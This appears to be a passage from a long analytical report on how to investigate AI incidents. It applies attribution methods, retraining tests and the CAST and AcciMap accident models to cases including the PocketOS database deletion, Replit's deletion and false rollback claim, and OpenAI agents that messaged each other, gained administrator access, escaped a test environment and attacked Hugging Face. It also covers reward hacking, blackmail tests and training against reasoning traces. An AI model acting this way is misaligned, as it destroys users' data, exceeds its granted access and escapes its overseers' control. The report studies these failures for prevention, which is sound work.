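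I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

- θ* is the list of the trained model's weights.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly.
- ∇L is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around θ*, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side, so that multiplying the two lists produces a single number.

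The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient for *z* is the push that the example gives to the weights. H⁻¹ converts this push into the resulting shift in the weights, and the gradient for *z′* converts that shift into an effect on the output. A large positive score means that the model would probably have assigned *z′* a lower probability if *z* had not been in its training data.

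The Hessian takes the most computation because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations. Rosser and Lee used one called EK-FAC in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, and needed about two hours on eight high-end processors to score 25,000 training documents for a model of that size. Developers train on far more data than this. Even with much smaller models, Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of about five million sentences.

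The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats a score as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that example.

Researchers can check influence scores by retraining models on different data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data. It adds up the scores of the examples in each half and tests whether the totals rank the models in the same order as their losses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

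Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the right kind of training example. They trained one model with sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact and another without them, to confirm that those sentences had taught the pattern or fact. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but some did not contain the pattern or fact. The models were small and the patterns and facts were simple, so tracing a tendency such as recklessness is likely to be harder.

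Rosser and Lee ran a test much closer to what an investigator would want. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the risky examples is known to make a model misbehave more widely. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove before retraining.

| Method | Share of the bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
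|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparing the model's internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| A simple classifier trained on that activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each document | 97% | 0% |

The most compute-intensive method did little better than chance, and having another model read the documents worked best. But risky financial advice is easy to recognise, so this approach might work less well on subtler data.

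It lost most of that advantage on ordinary habits, however. Rosser and Lee used a small-scale version of the fine-tuning for OLMo 3 and tried to remove seven behaviours, including a tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents contained wording like this, yet removing the 10 per cent that each method ranked highest didn't reduce the tendency. Such filtering clearly affected only one of the seven behaviours, refusing harmful requests. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits, which suggests that the model had learned them earlier and that almost any assistant-like data would trigger them.

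Attribution has worked better for finding suspect training examples. Ai2 describes how Goodfire investigated a loss of safety in OLMo after preference training. The dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 pairs of answers, according to Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. Because Ai2 publishes the data, the researchers could read the suspect examples and test targeted changes, which outside investigators usually cannot do with a closed model.

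Different attribution methods can also identify different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results and treat the examples it identifies as leads.

### Retraining with one thing changed

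Retraining tests a cause directly, but the result depends on what replaces the suspect data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigated two behaviors of Gemini. The model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived workplace test. The researchers fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the example answers. Both behaviors appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the models used for OLMo's original data.

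They then looked for the prompts that contributed to each behavior. They found 734 prompts for the confusion about dates, where an answer mentioned a date, and 540 for blackmail, where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the other models' answers removed the behavior, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think the remaining Gemini answers made up for the deleted ones, although they can't explain exactly how. Suspect data may therefore have contributed to a behavior even if deleting it changes nothing.

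Anthropic ran the opposite test by adding flaws. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be open to reward hacking. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, the model attacked outside systems, in one case after describing the target as real. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, the retrained model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of eight production models did.

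Because the starting model is the same, the comparison shows that enough reward hacking in training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. All 80 environments were hackable, a much larger share than in a normal training mix. Mythos 5 was also among the eight models that never attacked in the simulation, though it had attacked real systems. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor, which fits the evidence. They also found it very hard to detect the problem with ordinary alignment tests, because their model misbehaved only where doing so could earn a high score.

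Anthropic also used retraining to test the effect of leaving something out of training. Its alignment environments teach a model where to stop, for example by giving it a task with a legitimate obstacle and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these environments and one without. It released the version without them because it worried that the environments made the model lazy, and staff found the released version more usable. The released version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs.

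Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of alignment environments. On the biased-reasoning scenarios, the saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released model improved to about 4.1, and the retrained model reached 2.8. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the environments out of the released model's training. The released model was also trained with a reward that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. If the retrained model wasn't, the alignment environments may not account for the whole difference between the two.

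### When no root cause turns up

"Root cause" sounds like a single object that a thorough search will find, but people use the term for the earliest flaw, for a flaw without which the harm would not have happened, and for the flaw most worth repairing. With the goblins, one reward fits all of these meanings fairly well. With GPT-4o, removing any one of several changes might have been enough to prevent the flattery, so none of them has a special claim to be the root. (Joint causes of this kind also cause trouble for linear causal models.)

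Anthropic did not find the cause of the biased reasoning, but it found that adding alignment environments reduced it. This doesn't show that their absence caused the bias, just as relief from a painkiller doesn't show that a lack of painkillers caused the headache. Their absence still counts as a latent condition, because the environments would have restrained the habit. A useful finding would state what was changed, how the model was tested, and the rates of biased reasoning with and without the change, and would leave the cause open.

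Repairing faulty training tasks is the most obvious fix, and developers can do it before any incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and restored those only after repairing them. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

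Some of these faults are easy to find if somebody looks. Anthropic accidentally let some rewards depend on the model's reasoning trace, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning and so spoil the evidence for later investigators. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have exposed the fault, which affected 8 per cent of environments. If 8 per cent of the samples were faulty, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 0.02 per cent (0.92¹⁰⁰). It is harder to make sure that the person checking knows what to look for.

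The evidence that repairing tasks works is weaker. Newer Claude models generally try to cross boundaries less often, which Anthropic attributes partly to its cleaner environments. But Anthropic changed many other things between models and has not confirmed the cause. The comparison from a shared copy of Mythos 5 is better evidence for adding alignment training than this trend is for repairing tasks.

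OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also gives some evidence that added training helps. It describes an internal model whose failures on long tasks led the company to pause access to it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This is one of the few cases where a developer identified a specific weakness, trained against it and saw the behaviour improve.

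For the model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI plans to add alignment rewards across reinforcement learning, make its graders harder to exploit and set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour rises during a run. Its report gives no results for these changes yet. A direct test would be to repeat part of a similar run with the faulty tasks repaired and check whether the rate of probing still rises.

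## Flaws in permissions, found by analysing who controls what

An agent can delete a database only if some account, key or tool lets it, whatever habits it learned in training. Investigators can usually inspect these permissions more easily than a model's weights, because they are settings that people chose. But several organisations may have chosen them, and settings that look sensible individually can together give an agent far more power than anyone intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a method that suits such cases, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory).

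### Accidents as a loss of control

CAST applies an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and expanded in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when controllers, Leveson's term for the people, organisations and software responsible for those constraints, fail to enforce them.

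A controller sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the current state. A thermostat's process model is a single number, the temperature at its sensor. If someone mounts it beside a sunny window, the rest of the house will be cold even though every part of the heating works. People's process models can also be mistaken, either from the start or because feedback is missing, wrong or late. The controllers, their commands and their feedback make up the control structure.

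Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, as an example. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had found no reaction with the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over time and nobody had repeated the tests. As pressure rose, an automatic system closed the exhaust to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The safety devices worked as designed until the reactor burst, so an investigator looking for a broken part would have found little to explain the explosion.

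### The five steps of CAST

Leveson set out the procedure in a handbook in 2019. Joel Parker Henderson's summary, *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, lists five steps:

1. Assemble the facts, including the loss, the hazardous state that led to it, the constraint that would have prevented it, and the events, described without blame.
2. Draw the control structure that existed for that hazard.
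3. Ask of each controller what it was responsible for, what it did, what it knew or believed, and why its action made sense at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, economic pressure or changes that nobody examined.
5. Recommend changes, give someone responsibility for each one, and check later whether they worked.

The third step is meant to counter hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know the outcome to see earlier signs as clearer and choices as simpler than they were at the time. Henderson treats phrases such as "should have" as a clue that an analyst shows this bias.

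MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* teaches the steps using Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after trying to take off from a runway that was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the pilots were on runway 26 and thought they were on runway 22. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from where they had stopped, and construction had made their airport chart wrong. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the change. Comair left it out of the pilots' flight papers because it trusted the control tower to broadcast such notices. The tower's broadcast did not include them all, and punishing or retraining pilots would not have fixed that gap.

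### What happened at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS founder Jer Crane published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

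According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. It found that a credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it send commands to Railway and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains. The agent used it to delete the production volume in a single request that took about nine seconds.

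PocketOS lost its live data, which cut off the rental firms' access to their bookings. The constraint is that no single unreviewed command may permanently erase live data.

Published accounts disagree on several facts, including whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not, so every token was "effectively root", with full control. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, and that the token in this incident had the broadest scope. Both seem partly right. PocketOS could have limited where the token worked, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists do not limit what a token can do. Only the sign-in scheme for outside apps has finer permissions. If the domains belonged to the production system, even a narrow token might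 have been able to delete the production volume. Customers were still asking for better-scoped keys after the incident, in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

Accounts of the backups vary too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the loss of all backups and significant data. PocketOS did lose access to the backups it could see in Railway when the volume was deleted, and the latest copy it could restore by itself was three months old. But Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane posted on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back, but did not specify which copy it came from.

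The often-repeated "30-hour outage" seems to be a misreading. Crane had waited roughly 30 hours for an answer about recovery when writing the post, and by then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with three months of data missing. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) repeats the figure and also describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Cursor is a separate product that lets users choose between models from several developers, so an analyst who relied on that article would treat two controllers as one.

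This incident caused harm before the eventual recovery, so it wasn't a near miss. Rental customers arrived on Saturday to collect cars for which the firms had no records, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

### The controllers and what they knew

The closest thing to a formal analysis is a prototype accident report that the blogger mhsu2112 produced from public sources with the help of two AI models and describes in *9 seconds*. The report presents its findings as provisional. It identifies several of the latent conditions but does not go through them controller by controller, as a CAST analysis would.

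The control structure has five main controllers. Anthropic shapes the model through training. Cursor supplies the scaffolding and can hold a command until the user approves it. PocketOS sets the task, writes project rules and decides which files the agent can access. The agent sends commands to Railway, which carries them out on the stored data. The constraints in the table are judgements about what each controller could have enforced.

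| Controller | Constraint to enforce | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user) | Keep powerful credentials away from the agent, and keep a recent independent backup | No warning about the token's reach when creating it |
| The agent | Delete nothing without a request, and check what a resource is before changing it | No prompt identifying the volume as live before deletion |
| Cursor (coding tool) | Hold destructive commands for approval | Unknown: whether Cursor could detect that this request was destructive |
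| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model to stop and ask when a task is blocked | Unknown: what Anthropic learns about such failures in customers' tools |
| Railway (hosting provider) | Make accidental deletion recoverable | No effective route from customers' earlier losses to a change in the design |

PocketOS kept the token in a file because it believed the token could only manage domains. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice of scope clear and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The mistake about the backups is harder to excuse, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Still, the MIT lecture distinguishes between available and observable information, and a line in a manual can be available for years without anyone at a small company noticing it.

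The agent's reasons for the deletion are uncertain. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. This is weak evidence, though many reports treated it as a confession. Anthropic's work on its own incidents showed that a model's account of its beliefs can prove little, and an explanation written after the damage, in reply to an upset user, is even weaker evidence. Rerunning the session from just before the deletion, with the volume clearly labelled as production, would help. If the agent then stopped, its mistaken belief about the volume mattered, whereas if it continued, a better label would not have been enough.

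The rule that the agent quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A sensible reader would apply the rule to that deletion too, but a specification has a gap if it relies on readers to do so.

Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. An investigator would need the session's settings to learn whether this protection was on and what it could detect. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Models differed widely in Anthropic's later simulations of blocked coding jobs, so the choice of model could have mattered a great deal, but they do not show how often Opus 4.6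 would look for another credential in this situation.

Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, ran any authenticated command immediately. This made sense when the commands came from scripts that a developer had written and tested, because a script can't respond to a confirmation box. The API worked as its designers intended, as did the exhaust valve at Moerdijk.

### Flaws in the structure as a whole

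When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway emailed a link for restoring it and waited 48 hours before making the deletion permanent. The email was feedback to a human controller, and the delay gave that person time to act on it. A deletion through the API triggered neither the email nor the delay. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would probably have been long enough.

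PocketOS's defences also depended on one another. The visible backups disappeared with the volume, so one command removed both the data and the most obvious way to restore it. The written rules relied on the same model that was making the mistake.

Leveson asks whether the controller responsible for a constraint also has the authority to enforce it. PocketOS was responsible for its customers' data but could not add a delay to Railway's API. Railway could add one but had left customers to choose safe tokens. Cursor could intercept the agent's commands but could not tell Railway to treat them differently from a developer's script. As in the Comair case, each company could reasonably assume that the protection existed elsewhere.

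The API's users had also changed. Crane notes that Railway promoted a connection for AI agents on 23 April, the day before the deletion, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that agents are stretching the assumptions behind the API. As with the untested catalyst, a design that was acceptable under earlier conditions stayed in place as they changed.

### Could a person or a script have done the same?

The prototype report argues that a person, an automated job or someone using a stolen laptop could have deleted the database with the same token. This is correct about what the token allowed, and an earlier incident directly supports it. Eleven days before, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API command. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and choosing the one that held the live data. The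 post does not mention an AI agent.

A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So at least one person at Railway knew about the difference before the PocketOS incident, and a customer had already suffered from it. Railway closed the gap only after Crane's post drew wide attention. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains the change by contrasting people with agents: "A human hesitates before a bad command." The loss on 13 April shows that hesitation did not reliably protect people either.

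But the two deletions began differently. The customer in April meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and it searched for a key that it hadn't been given for its task. An ordinary script for managing domains would never do that. A person could, but most developers who hit a credential problem in staging would probably ask a colleague before trying a key from an unrelated file.

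The claim is therefore much stronger about what was possible than about what was likely. Frequency matters because companies can run agents so often. If an agent makes a guess like this once in 100,000 sessions, and 1,000 companies each run 100 sessions a week, those companies will lose an average of one database a week. Nobody has published the real rate for agents or for people, so a comparison between them would be guesswork.

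The distinction also affects which repairs to choose. A delay before deletion would have helped in both cases. A token limited to managing domains would have stopped the agent but would not have protected the customer who had a legitimate reason to delete volumes.

### Replit's deletion and OpenAI's shared credential

A different permission flaw let Replit's coding agent delete a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application in a tool that already gave the agent access to the live data, so it did not need to find a stray key. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back. In STAMP's terms, it gave its human controller false feedback, which could have led him to give up on a working recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that development and production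 databases would be separated automatically. That addresses the access directly, whereas another instruction to leave the database alone would have relied on the agent obeying it.

At OpenAI, many research workloads shared, by design, one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI reports that agents used the credential in May to write notes to one another, which required no hacking, and that it later helped them gain administrator access to the service. The credential was a latent condition in both events. It had been harmless while agents only downloaded packages, but it also let them leave files that agents from other runs could read.

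On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads and made other repairs. An investigator who had looked no further than the shared credential would have declared the problem solved, but within days agents got out of the test environment by another route and attacked Hugging Face. Removing a latent condition can be worthwhile even when it isn't enough to prevent the next incident.

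### Least privilege, separate identities and undo

CAST's last step is to recommend changes to the control structure. Three standard security remedies apply to these incidents. The first is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its current job requires. The second is giving each agent its own account and credentials, so that it doesn't borrow a person's or share them with other agents. The third is making actions reversible, which leaves time to undo a mistake before it becomes permanent.

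Least privilege would have prevented the PocketOS deletion if it had applied to every credential the agent could read. When one credential did not work, the agent found a stronger one. Restricting an agent's own account while leaving a powerful key in a nearby file may only change which key it uses. The main drawbacks of least privilege are labour and interruptions. Someone has to work out what each job needs and update the permissions when the job changes, and an agent with too little access will stop partway through legitimate work.

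If each agent has its own identity, an operator can revoke one agent's access without disrupting everyone else, and can see in a log which agent did what. When many workloads share a credential, as they did at OpenAI, investigators can't tell them apart by account name. Railway now encourages agents to connect through a service where the user signs in with a browser, selects projects and receives short-lived tokens. An agent connected this way could still find an old token on the same computer and use the ordinary API, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

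*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive such limits before an accident. It uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a companion to CAST that looks for ways a planned system could cause harm. In its example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts for a user who has booked treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The leak comes from combining the tools, each of which works properly.

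The researchers derive a rule from this possible loss that no email may contain details private to someone other than its recipient. Software outside the agent would check every tool call against this rule. It would always block some actions, require some, allow some without asking, and refer others to the user. Only this last group needs approval, so that users don't start approving by reflex.

Doshi and colleagues tested a mathematical model of this design. Without the rules, an automated checker quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none up to the limited length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and work as intended in the model, but the researchers had not yet built a working product to test. The protection would also fail if a tool labelled private data as public.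 The researchers accept reduced autonomy as part of the tradeoff and recommend narrow agents over general ones, because the safety requirements of a general agent are so hard to specify.

Making actions reversible requires the least foresight, because it works whatever the reason for a deletion. Railway's API now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, and Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups. Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion within minutes, so this change would very probably have reduced it to a short outage. Railway could measure the wider effect by counting how many API deletions customers undo.

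Keeping deleted data recoverable also has drawbacks. The provider has to store data that customers no longer want, and someone deleting personal information may have good reason to want it gone at once. Some methods also complicate the software. Willison's *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* summarises an argument against marking individual database records as deleted while leaving them in place, because every later query then has to exclude them. Moving deleted records to a separate table avoids much of this trouble, as does delaying the deletion of a whole volume. An undo option is little help when the harmful act is a leaked document or a break-in at another company, so it could not replace the other remedies in the OpenAI case.

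Of the three, a delay before destructive actions looks like the best first repair for a hosting provider, because one change protects every customer, including those who chose the wrong token. For a company that uses agents, finding out which credentials those agents can already read is more urgent.

### STAMP and AI systems

Most published applications to AI use STPA to look for hazards in advance. MIT PSAS, a safety research group, lists a 2023 study of an aircraft controlled by a neural network and a 2025 analysis of health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The 2025 analysis covered systems that support clinical decisions and found recurring problems such as unused or delayed feedback and inadequate oversight. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs safety analysis. The hazards it identified included an unlogged model call and a report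 emailed before its errors were resolved.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examined a very simple control system containing AI and concluded that STPA can identify causes of a loss of control. It leaves open whether STPA can identify every such cause in very advanced AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have mostly used STPA where people agree on what counts as an unsafe outcome, such as a plane crash. This could make STPA harder to apply to an agent whose answers are subtly biased than to one that deletes a database.

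There is still little evidence that these methods outperform older ones. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies compare STPA with the process industry's most common method, and that many of the published comparisons have methodological weaknesses. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that a detailed analysis can create false confidence, because people may assume that a system that has passed it is safe. An analyst would create this false confidence by leaving Cursor out of the PocketOS diagram and then reporting that every controller had been repaired.

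CAST avoids assigning blame, which also limits its use to insurers and courts, who need to know who was responsible and for how much. *AUDITA* (2026) therefore proposes certified records of multi-agent systems that could support both a blame-free inquiry and a claim for damages. Even complete records would omit much of the information about people that CAST requires. At Moerdijk, the accident report did not explain why the designers had left out automatic help for operators during a restart, and Leveson could not find the reason in the documents. Finding out why Railway protected its dashboard and not its API would likewise mean asking the people who made that choice.

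## Decisions in the organisation around the agent

Choices like Railway's often look sensible to the people who make them. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, wanted to explain how a series of sensible choices by different people can end in disaster. His account is useful for understanding the AI incidents of 2026, because staff at OpenAI saw several warning signs and let the tests continue.

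### Pressure and drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures daily work as movement within three boundaries: the point where the company fails financially, the point where staff have more work than they will accept, and the point where the work becomes unsafe. Managers steer away from financial failure by demanding efficiency, and staff steer away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Under both pressures, work tends to drift towards the safety boundary.

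A team might start by reading every transcript from an agent's tests. When the number of tests doubles, it starts reading half of them. Before a busy release it reads only the ones that software has flagged, and it keeps doing so afterwards. Each change saves time and causes no visible harm, so nobody has a reason to reverse it.

Having several defences makes the drift harder to notice, because people usually see no effect when one defence stops working. A shortcut may also be safe only as long as nobody in another department has taken one. Rasmussen traces this in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. Excess cargo and passengers had made the ship less stable, and its transfer to Zeebrugge had changed how the crew docked. People in different departments were trying to save money or time, and none of them could easily see what the others had done.

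Rasmussen concludes that the conditions for an accident of this kind are already in place before the final error. If someone had prevented that error, a different one would probably have triggered the accident later. He also explains why investigators so often blame front-line staff. Written rules can't cover every situation, and people almost never follow them to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike simply by obeying every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule.

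Rasmussen's evidence comes from case histories of accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These cases make drift plausible, but they can't show how often organisations under the same pressures stay safe.

### How to draw an AcciMap

An AcciMap is Rasmussen's diagram of an accident's causes, arranged in levels from equipment up to government and connected by arrows. One of his examples is a lorry that went into a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The lowest levels contain the snow, the boulder beside the road and the lorry's speed. Higher up are the delivery schedule, the budget for road maintenance and national transport policy. An analyst can draw one roughly like this:

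1. Choose the critical event, the moment when people lost control of the hazard.
2. Add the events before and after it, with the relevant equipment and surroundings on the level below.
3. For each item, ask which decision made it possible or more likely, and place that decision at the level of whoever took it.
4. Draw an arrow from each decision to its effects. One decision can have several effects, and one event can have several causes.
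5. Continue upwards until the evidence runs out, and mark any arrow that is only an inference.

Unlike HFACS, an AcciMap has no fixed list of categories, so analysts can include causes that nobody anticipated. This also makes maps by different analysts harder to compare.

For the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' return to the public internet on 8 July is a reasonable critical event. Most of the lower half of the map comes from OpenAI's technical report, but the upper half has to come from other documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August and that most of them dated from 2023.

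| Level | Decisions and conditions | Effect on the levels below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Californian and EU rules on advanced models | Shaped OpenAI's public framework, which covers only some internal models |
| Industry | No common standard for disclosing such incidents | Left OpenAI to decide which behaviour mattered |
| OpenAI's management | Ageing safety rules; monitoring of reasoning traces that concentrated on staff's coding agents | Left research runs with less monitoring |
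| Research and security staff | Tests of maximum ability with some safeguards off; a shared package service; advice on 27 June to let a run continue; the restart on 7 July | Gave agents access to the service and more time to use it |
| Events | Agents exchanged messages, got beyond the test environment and attacked Hugging Face | None |
| Equipment and surroundings | Possibly impossible tasks; unknown flaws in the package service; other people's credentials exposed on the internet | Not applicable, though these conditions made the events above more likely |

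One arrow runs from the choice of where to monitor to the advice on 27 June. Staff had an alert about network activity, but no monitor was checking the agents' reasoning as they worked. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports the arrow, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the attack, so detecting this attack is an easier test than detecting an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

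OpenAI had turned safeguards off to measure how well its models could hack. This also made alerts about hacking less informative, because the models were supposed to be hacking.

The arrows from the top two levels are much weaker. The framework covers the risk that internal models will get around oversight, so it may have applied to this model. Nothing published shows that a stricter law or industry standard would have changed what staff did in June. Investigators should still include these levels, but as questions to ask.

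### What staff knew at each decision

A fair list of missed warnings must separate what people had found at the time from what they learned later. OpenAI's technical report makes this possible for most of the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | What staff did | What they had found | What they did not know, or OpenAI has not said |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | Those observations | Whom the team told, and whether it knew that agents had also written to Hugging Face with strangers' credentials |
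| 27 June | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems | Agents had gained administrator access to that service the day before |
| 5 July | Responders took the service offline after it crashed, and revoked agents' credentials | An unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level compromise | Leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the message board existed or what it meant |
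| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations | The flaws it had just repaired | The service had another flaw, and agents would be back on the internet within about a day |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the newly announced intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face's public announcement | OpenAI's own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Responders investigated an alert and began stopping the tests | Unusual account activity on the package service | The connection to Hugging Face, which emerged the next day |

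Even this version is open to hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, and each group tended to rate its own ending as more likely than people who had heard no ending did.

A timeline encourages the same mistake because its writer leaves out everything that led nowhere. If the monitoring tool raised 50 alerts about hacking tests in June (OpenAI hasn't published the real number), the table contains one of them, but the on-call staff had to handle all 50. The table also combines facts that different people knew separately, and it uses the term "message board" for what may have looked in May like a few stray files.

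To reduce the bias, an investigator can ask whether the facts available on the day were enough to justify an easy precaution. Nobody outside OpenAI can answer this for May, because the company has not described how the team interpreted its observations or what it did next.

The advice on 27 June looks weak by this standard. The responders had already worked out that agents were using an internal service in ways nobody intended. That was enough to put the test's isolation in doubt, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, and pausing one run would probably have caused little disruption. They may have had a good reason that OpenAI hasn't published, and some scanning was normal in a hacking test.

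The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents and restarting the tests meant running similar agents again in the same environment. Fixing the known flaws and resuming work is often reasonable after an ordinary break-in, when the attacker is somewhere else.

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand it. This finding depends least on hindsight, because the poor communication within the company was a flaw whether or not an attack followed.

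Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Both accounts are too general to fit 27 June. "Missed" is wrong because staff noticed the signal and investigated it, and "hindsight" is too generous because the responders recognised the messaging at the time. OpenAI's statement also does not specify which signals it means or whether an earlier response would have prevented the attack. The company is reviewing its response processes separately, and the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the earlier incidents.

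### Anthropic's partner and its own workload

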